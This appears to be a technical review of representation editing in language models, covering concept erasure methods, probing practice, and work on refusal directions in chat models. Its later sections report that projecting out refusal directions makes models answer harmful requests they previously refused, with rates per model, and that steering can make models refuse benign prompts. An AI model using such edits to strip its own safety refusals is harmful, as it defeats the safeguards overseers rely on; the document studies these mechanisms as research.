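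In the derivation by Cho and colleagues, that common direction is the average final state. Final states cluster around this average rather than around zero, so a difference-in-means direction that overlaps with it will have a non-zero gate on almost any text, even text unrelated to the target. Its footprint will also partly reflect general word frequency. A developer trying to remove cruelty may therefore shift the balance between common and rare words on every topic.

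### Removing an emotion's words

Dang and Ngo correct for this overlap by first projecting the average state of the contrasting texts out of the direction. They tested the method with and without this correction on four emotions: happiness, sadness, anger and fear. To find a direction for sadness, they took 120 short stories that convey sadness without naming it and compared their final-layer states with those from stories about the other three emotions. Both sets had the same genre and topics, so the difference should mostly reflect the emotion.

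The stories never named their emotion, but the footprints consisted largely of words for it. Projecting out "happy" mainly suppressed tokens such as "joyful" and "delighted", and projecting out "sad" suppressed "melancholy" and "loneliness". This makes sense because a direction at the last layer can only affect the output by making some tokens more likely and others less likely.

With the edit switched on, three models wrote stories on 40 new topics, each with a main character who was supposed to feel a given emotion. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then chose the character's strongest emotion from a list of twelve, or "neutral". The table gives averages over the three models for happy, sad and afraid.

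| Strength | Emotion words, corrected direction | Judged emotion, corrected | Emotion words, plain direction | Judged emotion, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −3.6 points | −14% | −1.1 points |
| 2 | −43% | −10.8 points | −26% | −10.6 points |
| 3 | −60% | −19.2 points | +470% | −21.4 points |

The ordinary projection, strength 1, removed about a quarter of the emotion's words and barely changed the emotion the judge saw in the story. Strength 3 subtracts the component three times, which reverses it and doubles its size. Even then, most of the stories were still recognisably happy, sad or fearful.

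The two columns use different units, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The 60% is a relative fall in the rate of emotion words, while the 19-point fall is in the share of stories that the judge gave the intended label. The judge gave that label to between 57% and 93% of the unedited stories, depending on the emotion, so the relative fall in judged emotion was probably between a fifth and a third, still far smaller than the fall in emotion words. The judge also made errors. On 160 stories with known labels, it was right 65.6% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

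The high strength also substantially changed between 53% and 62% of the models' answers to unrelated instructions. With the plain direction, Gemma-2-9B started repeating emotion words in a loop, and this one model accounts for the 470% increase. A negative gate might explain how an edit meant to remove such words could multiply them, as in the example with the state (−3, 4), but Dang and Ngo don't identify the cause of the loop.

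Anger behaved differently. The footprint of the "angry" direction consisted mainly of closing quotation marks after question marks and exclamation marks, because the angry characters in these stories shout at each other. Projecting it out removed the shouted dialogue, but the models expressed the anger in the narration instead. At strength 3, the share of stories the judge labelled angry fell from 90% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 90% to 85% in Gemma-2-9B, and stayed at 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen model, anger words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per hundred words. The direction had captured how the training stories typically express anger, and the models had other ways to write an angry character.

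The prompt asked for a sad or angry character, so this experiment tested instructed behaviour and is only indirect evidence about value dispositions. The model can attend to an instruction at every token, so a weak unprompted tendency might be easier to suppress. But wherever the emotion comes from, if the earlier layers still compute a sad plot, penalising sad words will mostly produce a sad plot in other words.

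### What one direction cannot remove

The formula also shows a limit of this kind of edit. Apart from the stretch factor, the whole effect of a projection at strength s at any one position is the vector s√d κ f. The size of this vector is proportional to the gate, so the projection removes little when the state has only a small component along u.

A developer can compensate by raising s, but s multiplies the bias everywhere. Suppose the cosine is typically 0.10 in text that shows the behaviour and 0.03 in ordinary text. Tripling s has the same effect on the logits as raising these cosines to 0.30 and 0.09, so the ratio of wanted to unwanted change stays the same. Dang and Ngo conclude that if every direction that spares ordinary text has a small gate on the behaviour, no single direction can remove the behaviour without collateral damage. The argument would not apply to a direction whose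 gate was exactly zero on all ordinary text, since zero times any strength is still zero. Real states vary too much for that, so in practice the limit depends on how well the gate separates the two kinds of text.

A projection at the model's output seems unable to change emotional tone much. At strength 1, the corrected projection changed the top-scoring token at only 5% to 15% of positions in stories with the target emotion, across all eight models and four emotions. Tone builds up over hundreds of tokens, few of which depend on any one direction. Refusal differs because the model's first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses.

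A value disposition could resemble either case, depending on how the model expresses it. If a model must answer "jail" or "fine" in a single word, one token expresses its severity, and an output projection with the right footprint may well flip the answer. If the model writes a page about an offender, its severity can show in which facts it mentions, how it describes motives and what it leaves out. Most of the words involved are ordinary, such as "again", "knew" and "although", and penalizing them would damage the model's writing on every subject.

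### Stereotypes in ten models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried projections on social stereotypes in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built their directions from contrasting pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word embeddings, but used the model's states for short phrases such as "He is" and "She is".

The test was StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a context sentence and three continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation says he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one says he went to college and is a teacher, and the third is an unrelated sentence about dogs. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so a model with no preference scores 50.

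Chand and colleagues compared two kinds of projection with a prompt that asked the model to avoid bias and with BiasEdit, which trains small networks to change the model's weights. They ran each technique 40 times, across ten models and four targets (gender, profession, race and religion), and counted a run as a success if the stereotype score for the target went down at all.

| Technique | Runs in which the stereotype score fell |
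|---|---|
| Projection at the penultimate layer | 35% |
| Projection at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt asking for unbiased answers | 45% |
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |

An edit that pushed the score up or down at random would lower it in nearly half of the runs, so 35% gives no sign that the penultimate-layer projection reduced stereotyping. Extending the projection to five layers helped only slightly. The success criterion would also count a model whose score fell from 50 to 40 as a success, even though that model would have acquired the opposite preference.

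Chand and colleagues call the penultimate-layer projection "logit steering", but the logit-bias formula does not strictly apply to it, because one more layer processes the edited state. Sinii and colleagues found that, in the Qwen model, a vector added just before the last layer acted partly on the word scores directly and partly through that layer's feedforward block. The vector lost much of its benefit when they let it bypass the layer. Chand and colleagues also computed their directions from final-layer states but applied them one or more layers earlier. This mismatch may account for some of the weak results, since Sinii and colleagues found that the vectors that worked best at different layers pointed in quite different directions.

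The design of StereoSet probably accounts for some more. A direction built from phrases like "Black person" and "White person" should mostly affect words that name or describe those groups. The stereotyped sentence about the neighbour contains no such word, and its probability depends on ordinary tokens like "speak" and "English". The benchmark also scores prewritten sentences, so the edit cannot change an early word and thereby alter the rest of the text, as the word "To" did for mathematics.

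Chand and colleagues were mainly concerned with side effects on the other three categories. They measured these with a combined score, which multiplies a measure of coherence by a measure of how close the stereotype score is to 50. Across all four techniques, this score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations on untargeted categories. On the targeted category, it improved significantly in only 20.6% of 160 runs. A worse score can mean more stereotyping, less coherent language or both, and for religion it is based on just 78 test items. Critics of StereoSet also object to its spelling and grammar and doubt that all of its "stereotypes" are harmful. The 31.5% figure pools projection with prompting and weight editing, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much of the damage a projection alone would do.

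## Can a new classifier still read the disposition after the edit?

An output-space edit doesn't change the earlier layers, so the question is about the edited vectors and anything the model computes from them. A probe trained before the edit may rely on the direction that was removed, in which case it would fail even if the vectors still encoded the disposition in other ways. A better test is to train a new probe after the edit, like the nonlinear classifier that recovered most gender labels from debiased word vectors. Methods for "concept erasure" are meant to make new probes fail too.

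### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which goes on removing directions until new classifiers stop working:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. For a yes-or-no property, this gives a weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every vector, so that this classifier now scores all of them the same.
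3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, project out its weights as well, and repeat until no new linear classifier beats guessing the most common label.

A linear classifier could at first separate male-biased from female-biased GloVe word vectors perfectly, but after 35 rounds of INLP it scored 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten rounds of INLP with projecting out ten hand-picked directions, one for each word pair that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. A new linear classifier scored 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked directions were removed. Much of the gender information evidently lay outside the hand-picked directions.

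INLP can remove many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession on biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer with 768 numbers per vector. Accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Why the mean difference works better than a classifier's weights

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that projecting out the difference between the two class averages once could do what INLP needed 10 to 15 projections to do.

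A small example shows why the two directions differ. Let z be +1 for harsh answers and −1 for lenient ones, let n be random noise (a standard normal variable), and let each vector be (z + n, n). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference lies along the first axis. But the best classifier's weights point along (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and gives z exactly.

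Projecting out (1, −1) leaves only a multiple of z + 2n, and a new probe can still predict z from that with about 69% accuracy. Projecting out the mean difference instead leaves (0, n), which contains no information about z.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain INLP's slow progress geometrically. The weights of its classifier, a support vector machine, depend mostly on the examples near the boundary between the classes, while an average uses every example. However, a few outliers can skew an average.

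They also examined why INLP had improved scores on a word-similarity test and two association tests more than the single projection did. Adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvements, so those gains had little to do with removing gender.

### When linear erasure holds

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit defeats all linear probes if and only if it leaves every class with the same average vector. After this linear erasure, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (the family that includes the usual training objectives for probes).

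If the class averages coincide, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing each vector with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss, and here it turns every vector into the same point, where the predictor can only make a constant guess. Conversely, if two averages differ, tilting the predictor slightly along their difference reduces the cross-entropy loss, so the constant guess was not optimal.

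For a concept with two classes, one projection is therefore enough. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and u = δ/|δ|. Projection is linear, so the new difference is

δ − (δ·u)u = δ − |δ|u = 0.

This is the difference-in-means method introduced at the start, and it achieves exact linear erasure on the vectors used to compute the averages. For a concept with k classes, you generally need to remove k − 1 directions.

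Projecting out any other unit vector v leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap, where c is the cosine between v and δ. For example, projecting out a direction found from word pairs leaves 60% of the gap if its cosine with δ is 0.8, and still leaves 31% if the cosine is 0.95.

Once the model has normalised its final vector, each logit is a linear function of that vector. The theorem therefore implies that if a developer projects out the mean difference at that point, every token has the same average logit in both classes. For example, "prison" scores no higher on average where the unedited model would have been harsh than where it would have been lenient. But that average could still be high in both classes, and individual cases can differ as much as before.

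### LEACE step by step

A plain projection can remove more than it needs to. In the example above, it turned (z + n, n) into (0, n), which deleted the noise in the first coordinate along with z. That noise might have been something useful.

The method that Belrose and colleagues propose, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the smallest average change that still equalises the class averages. It first whitens the vectors, which means rescaling and rotating them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. Next it finds the part of each whitened vector that lies along the whitened mean difference. Finally it undoes the whitening on that part and subtracts the result from the original vector. In symbols,

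x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average, W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the whitened mean difference.

For the vector (z + n, n), LEACE subtracts z from the first coordinate, which leaves (n, n). It calculates how much to remove using the classifier's direction, (1, −1), and removes that amount along the mean difference, (1, 0). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the plain projection.

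Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the same kind of biographies. New logistic-regression probes for gender performed at chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between the profession classifier's success rates for men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained that classifier on the edited vectors, however, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear probe could read gender from those vectors.

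### Small samples and other data

The guarantee covers the examples used to fit the eraser. On new data, a gap remains between the class averages, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the square of this gap grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. This result holds for whitened vectors when the signal is reasonably strong.

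Error in the estimated direction can matter a great deal because language models have so many dimensions. Suppose a developer estimates the direction from the difference between the average vectors of 60 harsh and 60 lenient answers. Each vector has 4,096 coordinates with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the true class averages are 6 apart. Sampling error then adds a random vector of length about 11.7 to the estimated difference. The estimate has a cosine of only about 0.46 with the true direction, and projecting it out leaves 89% of the true gap between the class averages. The error should usually be smaller in real models, whose residual vectors vary mostly along far fewer directions, but 120 examples is still a small sample.

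The theorem also doesn't cover other kinds of text, so projecting out a direction computed from criminal cases may leave a difference in averages on school discipline cases. Mixing both kinds of case doesn't fully solve this, because averages that are equal overall can still be unequal within each kind. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender may be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single profession.

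He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable when the concept correlates with something the edit is supposed to keep. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, s for the seriousness of the offence and h for harshness, both +1 or −1. Harsh and lenient answers are equally common, and 80% of the harsh ones concern serious offences, compared with 20% of the lenient ones. The class averages are then (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1). Projecting out their difference leaves a single number, proportional to s − 0.6h:

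| Case | Harsh answer | Lenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious offence | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Minor offence | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Both columns average zero when the cases are properly weighted, so linear erasure holds. But if you know the offence is serious, you can still read harshness perfectly by checking whether the number is below 1. The edit also makes seriousness harder to read, because the lenient answer for a minor offence and the harsh answer for a serious one are now fairly close together.

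He et al. tested this on image models rather than language models. In hospital X-rays, they tried to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. By their formula, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a ranking score (AUROC) of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the edited vectors scored below 0.89 overall. The same kind of leak persisted in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

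In any realistic set of sentencing answers, the harshness of the sentence probably correlates with the seriousness of the offence. A good probing study would therefore compare harsh and lenient answers to offences of similar seriousness.

### Nonlinear structure

Two classes can have the same average after the edit and still differ in the rest of their distributions. Suppose one coordinate is normally distributed with mean zero in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 for lenient answers and 3 for harsh ones. Logistic regression gives this coordinate zero weight and does no better than chance. But a rule that classifies an answer as harsh whenever the coordinate's absolute value exceeds about 1.57 is right 74% of the time, if the classes are equally common.

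Even a cut-off on the raw value can beat chance here, since labelling everything above 1.57 as harsh is correct 62% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem Belrose and colleagues proved, which concerns convex losses and not accuracy, but "no linear probe can read it" is slightly stronger than their result.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the information left after projection. On the word vectors where INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a small neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 81.6% for a nonlinear classifier after their single projection. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used. It scored at chance, so testing with it alone would have suggested that the gender information was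 gone.

### Seven traits in three models

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) ran the closest test on something like a disposition, as a side experiment in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. They studied seven traits (sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour) in two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

For each trait, Razdan and Balamurugan used five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to do the opposite. They asked the same 20 questions under each instruction, which gave 200 answers per trait and model. For each answer, they averaged the residual vectors at an early layer over up to 50 generated tokens. They used 120 of these averages to fit the eraser, 40 to train a new linear probe and 40 to test it, and rotated these roles. They then repeated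 the experiment with test instructions that had not been used to fit the eraser or train the probe.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on the two classes, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The last column gives the squared size of the edit as a share of the vectors' total variance.

| Edit | New questions | New instructions | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
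| None | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0 |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 0.663 | 0.651 | 0.08 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 0.829 | 0.809 | 0.08 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.55 |
| Random, 1 direction | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.02 |
| Random, 20 directions | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.44 |

LEACE removed nearly 60% of the probe's advantage over chance. Removing 20 random directions changed the vectors over five times as much but barely reduced that advantage, so the drop wasn't just a result of changing the vectors. Removing the first INLP direction, which comes from a classifier's weights, reduced the advantage much less than LEACE did with an edit of about the same size, as we would expect from the toy example.

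The remaining 0.663 is above the 0.5 or so that these linear probes should have scored if LEACE had used the true class averages. Most of the excess presumably comes from fitting the eraser on 120 rows of 1,536 to 4,096 numbers each, so more data might well reduce it. But nobody tried a nonlinear probe, which might have scored considerably higher.

Razdan and Balamurugan also tested a soft filter, which shrinks some directions without deleting them. New probes scored 0.893 after this edit, the same as with no edit. A new linear probe can undo any such shrinking by enlarging its weights. If a developer subtracts only 90% of the component along u, perhaps to protect fluency, a new probe with enough data can still read the disposition as well as it could without the edit.

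These traits came from instructions, so the probe may have detected an instruction to be sycophantic rather than a tendency of the model's own. Testing on new instructions reduces that worry only a little, since they asked for the same thing. Razdan and Balamurugan also generated no text after the erasure, so we don't know whether the models would have been any less sycophantic.

### Erasers for nonlinear probes

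Several methods also try to defeat nonlinear probes. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a small neural network to predict the concept, then edit each vector in the direction that most affects the prediction. They restrict each step to directions in which similar, unedited vectors already vary, to try to preserve other information. Every eight rounds they retrain the network from scratch, because a new probe can find information that the previous one missed. An earlier paper, *Shielded Representations*, used the gradients of neural probes in a similar way.

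The strongest version of MANCE starts with two simpler edits. LEACE equalises the class averages, and a second projection removes the largest difference in how the two classes vary, like the one in the example with standard deviations 1 and 3. Across 119 settings, 39 of them from 13 language models, this version left less of the target concept readable than the best earlier method did under the same limit on damage to other concepts. The result is empirical, and Avitan and colleagues do not guarantee that a different probe would fail.

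*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that trains an encoder to turn a vector x into a code, and a decoder to rebuild x from the code and the concept label. A penalty on any statistical dependence between code and label pushes the concept out of the code. The code doesn't need to contain the concept because the decoder receives the label separately. Under ideal conditions, where the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, no probe of any kind can read the concept from the code, and the code keeps everything else.

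Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a finite sample meets neither condition exactly, but their results are still good. On BERT's vectors for biographies, a gender probe scored about 56%, which they describe as roughly chance, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the two versions of the best earlier method kept profession accuracy at 56% and 61%. On vectors from a Llama model, profession accuracy was about 81%, compared with 66% to 74% for the earlier method, but the gender probe still scored around 63%.

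Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a vector could hold the information in encrypted form, which would make even finding it infeasible. The newer guarantee doesn't refute the conjecture, because it assumes the hard part has already been done.

It also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the concept. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small violations of this assumption did little harm. But the violation is large for a value such as harshness, because it depends on what the offender did. Perfect erasure would also remove knowledge of harshness that the model needs. Nonlinear erasure is probably better suited to attributes like gender, where a developer may want a system to have no access to the information.

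### How to probe well

The first requirement is to train a new probe on vectors that were not used to fit the eraser. A probe trained and tested on the eraser's own fitting data scores at chance by construction, so its score doesn't show whether information about the disposition remains after the edit.

The test set should also differ from the training set in wording. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention a concept and then probed for it. They used instructions rather than projection to suppress the concept, but their precautions also apply here. They tested on held-out prompts and included near misses, which are texts close in meaning that don't express the concept. They also tried several ways of combining the vectors of different tokens. With only the last token, the probe's score for the forbidden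 concept was at most 0.278 higher than when no prompt had mentioned it. With an average over all tokens, the difference reached 0.632, so testing only the last token would have missed more than half of the effect.

A high score can also reflect the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested measuring this with a control task. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag. The model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

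*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving each word one fixed random tag, which makes the task a fairly trivial memory exercise. In real language, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, though other tests there had suggested that this probe was the best.

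Other controls can suit the data better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes for whether a reasoning step will lead to a correct answer, which depends partly on the step's position. One control gives every step at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position. The equivalent for harshness would be to shuffle the harsh and lenient labels among answers to the same template. A probe that scores equally well on the shuffled labels has learned nothing about harshness.

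Simple probes do better on selectivity, but they cannot detect information that the edit leaves in nonlinear form. It therefore seems sensible to run both simple and nonlinear probes, each with its own control task, and to compare each probe's score after the edit with its scores on unedited vectors and after a random edit of equal rank.

### Readable does not mean used

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. They erased the property and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They found that a high probing score did not mean the model used the property.

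They had erased with INLP, which complicates the result. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and a classifier could still beat guessing, while LEACE removed only 17. The damage to BERT's word predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. Earlier work had found parts of speech easiest to read in earlier layers. So the layers where parts of speech were easiest to read were again not the ones where BERT relied on them most, and INLP, the cruder method, had misidentified the layer where BERT relied on them most.

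A property that a classifier can read sometimes matters a great deal to the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech at the input to every layer of several models, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. An older method that also guarantees linear erasure, but disturbs the vectors more, raised the loss to 3.24. Using only that method would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model depends on parts of speech.

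A transformer may also use information that every linear probe misses, because its layers are nonlinear. A linear probe that scores at chance shows that the disposition cannot be read linearly, for example by the output matrix, but a later feedforward block could still extract it from the same vector.

If a new probe succeeds after the edit, that is a reason to keep looking for the value disposition. The reason is stronger if the probe predicts the unedited model's choices rather than just which answer is harsher. Finding out whether the edited model acts on what the probe detects still requires a causal test.

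## Does the behaviour run through more than one direction?

The usual causal test is to project a direction out and see whether the behaviour remains. Researchers have used this test to map refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests, better than any other disposition. Nearly every chat model has this tendency, and refusals are usually easy to recognise.

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The first result suggests that the models need this direction to refuse, and the second suggests that it is enough to produce a refusal. Neither result rules out other directions that can do the same.

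It is also unclear what such a direction represents. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025; also described in *Minionese*) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some prompts suppressed refusal even though the model's vectors still represented the request as harmful.

### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on a model's answers instead of averaging vectors. In every model they tested, they found cones of directions that affect refusal, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all vectors λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the b's are orthogonal unit vectors and no λ is negative. The weakest directions in a cone had less effect as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported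 cones with more dimensions.

A single mechanism can produce a cone of effective directions, so finding a cone does not establish that there are several mechanisms. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the component along u = (1, 1)/√2. For an activation that lies along u, removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) halves that component. Removing any non-negative mix of the two reduces it by at least half, so every direction in this two-dimensional cone is effective.

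Orthogonal directions can also influence each other. If r and v are orthogonal, projecting out v leaves the component along r unchanged, because

r·(x − (x·v)v) = r·x − (x·v)(r·v) = r·x.

But this holds only where the edit happens, and the edit may cause later layers to write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either the difference-in-means direction or a second refusal direction orthogonal to it weakened the other in later layers. Similarly, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a persona direction suppresses refusal although its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model.

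Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing one leaves the cosine between the other and the residual vector unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. They found several refusal directions that roughly meet this condition, each with more effect than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded the effect of removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

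They read the additive effect as evidence of distinct mechanisms, but the toy example can produce it too. If u has equal parts along four axes, removing each axis takes away a quarter of the component along u, so the removals add up, and none of them changes the components along the other axes. It would be stronger evidence if different directions controlled different cases, and Wollschläger and colleagues have some evidence that they do. Choosing the best of a few sampled directions for each request had more effect than resampling answers with a single direction, although the advantage faded as the number of samples grew.

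### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a user asks a text-only model to transcribe a recording, leaves out information the question depends on, or assumes that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) collected eleven sets of such prompts from four benchmarks and computed a difference in means for each.

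They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions in Gemma 2 9B as typical, and the median of their 55 pairs is 0.57. The highest, 0.92, is between hate speech and help with crimes. The lowest, −0.06, is between incomplete questions and prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for mistaken refusals. Random directions in a space this large would have cosines close to zero, so 0.57 is a substantial overlap. But by the √(1 − c²) rule, projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.57 to another still leaves 82% of the other's gap between class averages, so the overlap is too small for one direction to substitute for another.

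Part of the overlap may come from the method. For ten of the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation on benign prompts from the same pool, so anything peculiar to that pool affects all ten.

Adding any of the directions at high strength made the models refuse almost everything, harmful or not, with a few exceptions for the "incomplete question" direction. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but a strength high enough to make a model refuse everything hides most differences between directions. At a moderate strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of benign prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56% to 82%.

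The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the "humanising" direction replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Along the "incomplete" direction it said it didn't understand, and along a direction derived from inappropriate topics it condemned the idea as morally reprehensible.

### What removing one direction left behind

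Joad and colleagues then projected directions out at every layer and counted how many refused prompts the models now answered. In their summary table, most single-kind directions transfer poorly. According to their appendix, a direction built from safety prompts only flipped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen-7B, and directions built from the best of five draws of specially filtered prompts flipped 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B. The summary table instead credits all three results to a direction built from all eleven kinds. The direction sampled evenly from all eleven kinds flipped far fewer refusals.

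| Direction built from | Qwen-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts, as in the eleven-way comparison | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| A fixed, filtered set of safety prompts | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| All eleven kinds, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered prompts, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

Joad and colleagues report in their main text that removing a "safety-derived" direction makes safety refusals collapse, yet the safety direction in their summary table has almost no effect. These findings appear to contradict each other, but the first two rows show how both can be true. The main text doesn't name the direction used, which was probably the one in the second row.

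Both safety directions came from the same dataset and the same number of prompts. In Gemma, directions from different samples of that dataset have an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 1.8% and 75.8%. Filtering the harmful prompts, the benign prompts or both presumably matters. The two directions in the lower half of the table also share their benign prompts with the fixed safety set, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement comes from mixing different kinds of refusal.

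The weak directions also fail on the kinds of refusal they were meant to capture. Removing the first row's direction flipped only 7.6% of content-policy refusals in Qwen and 2.5% in Gemma. If safety refusals had their own mechanism and this direction captured it, removing the direction should have stopped most of them. Its failure on other kinds of refusal is therefore poor evidence that those kinds use separate mechanisms. In Qwen, removing the XSTest direction alone flipped 91.8% of refusals according to the appendix (73.5% in the summary table), including 81.1% of refusals of requests that were ill-posed or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma, it flipped about 1%.

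Joad and colleagues also removed the safety-derived direction and tested each kind of refusal separately, with 47 prompts per kind. The models still refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety prompts, and at least 30% in most cases. They conclude that these refusals rely on additional components. But Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the edit, so removing a "safety" direction also eliminated more than half of its non-safety refusals. The remaining refusals weren't limited to non-safety prompts either. Llama still refused 43% of the prompts in one of the safety sets, about as many as in the non-safety sets. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret, because the prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before the edit.

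### Matched prompts show more overlap

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared only two kinds of refusal but matched their prompts much more closely. They built 213 sets of four prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. For example, one might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the other for that of a real private individual. Each of these prompts has a nearly identical control that the model should answer.

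Across six models, the cosine between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79. It was 0.71 in the standard Gemma 2 9B. In the same model, Joad and colleagues' safety direction had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their directions for unsupported and unanswerable requests. Better matching may explain much of the difference. The choice of layer may too, because Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where it was highest.

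They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction. This follows from the cosine, so it isn't further evidence. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so for a cosine c the shared length is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even for two unrelated directions (c = 0).

In a separate experiment, a probe trained on safety refusals and their controls classified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals scored only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that models first commit to refusing through a shared process and then determine the grounds in later layers. The asymmetry suggests that knowledge refusals have a distinct component as well as a shared one. Probe results can't show whether the model needs that distinct component to refuse.

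Joad and colleagues looked for a core of features shared by eleven kinds of refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a residual vector as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. For each kind, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each fires on refused prompts than on answered ones. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. But lists this long could include the same rarely firing features in their lower ranks every time, so the true core may be much smaller.

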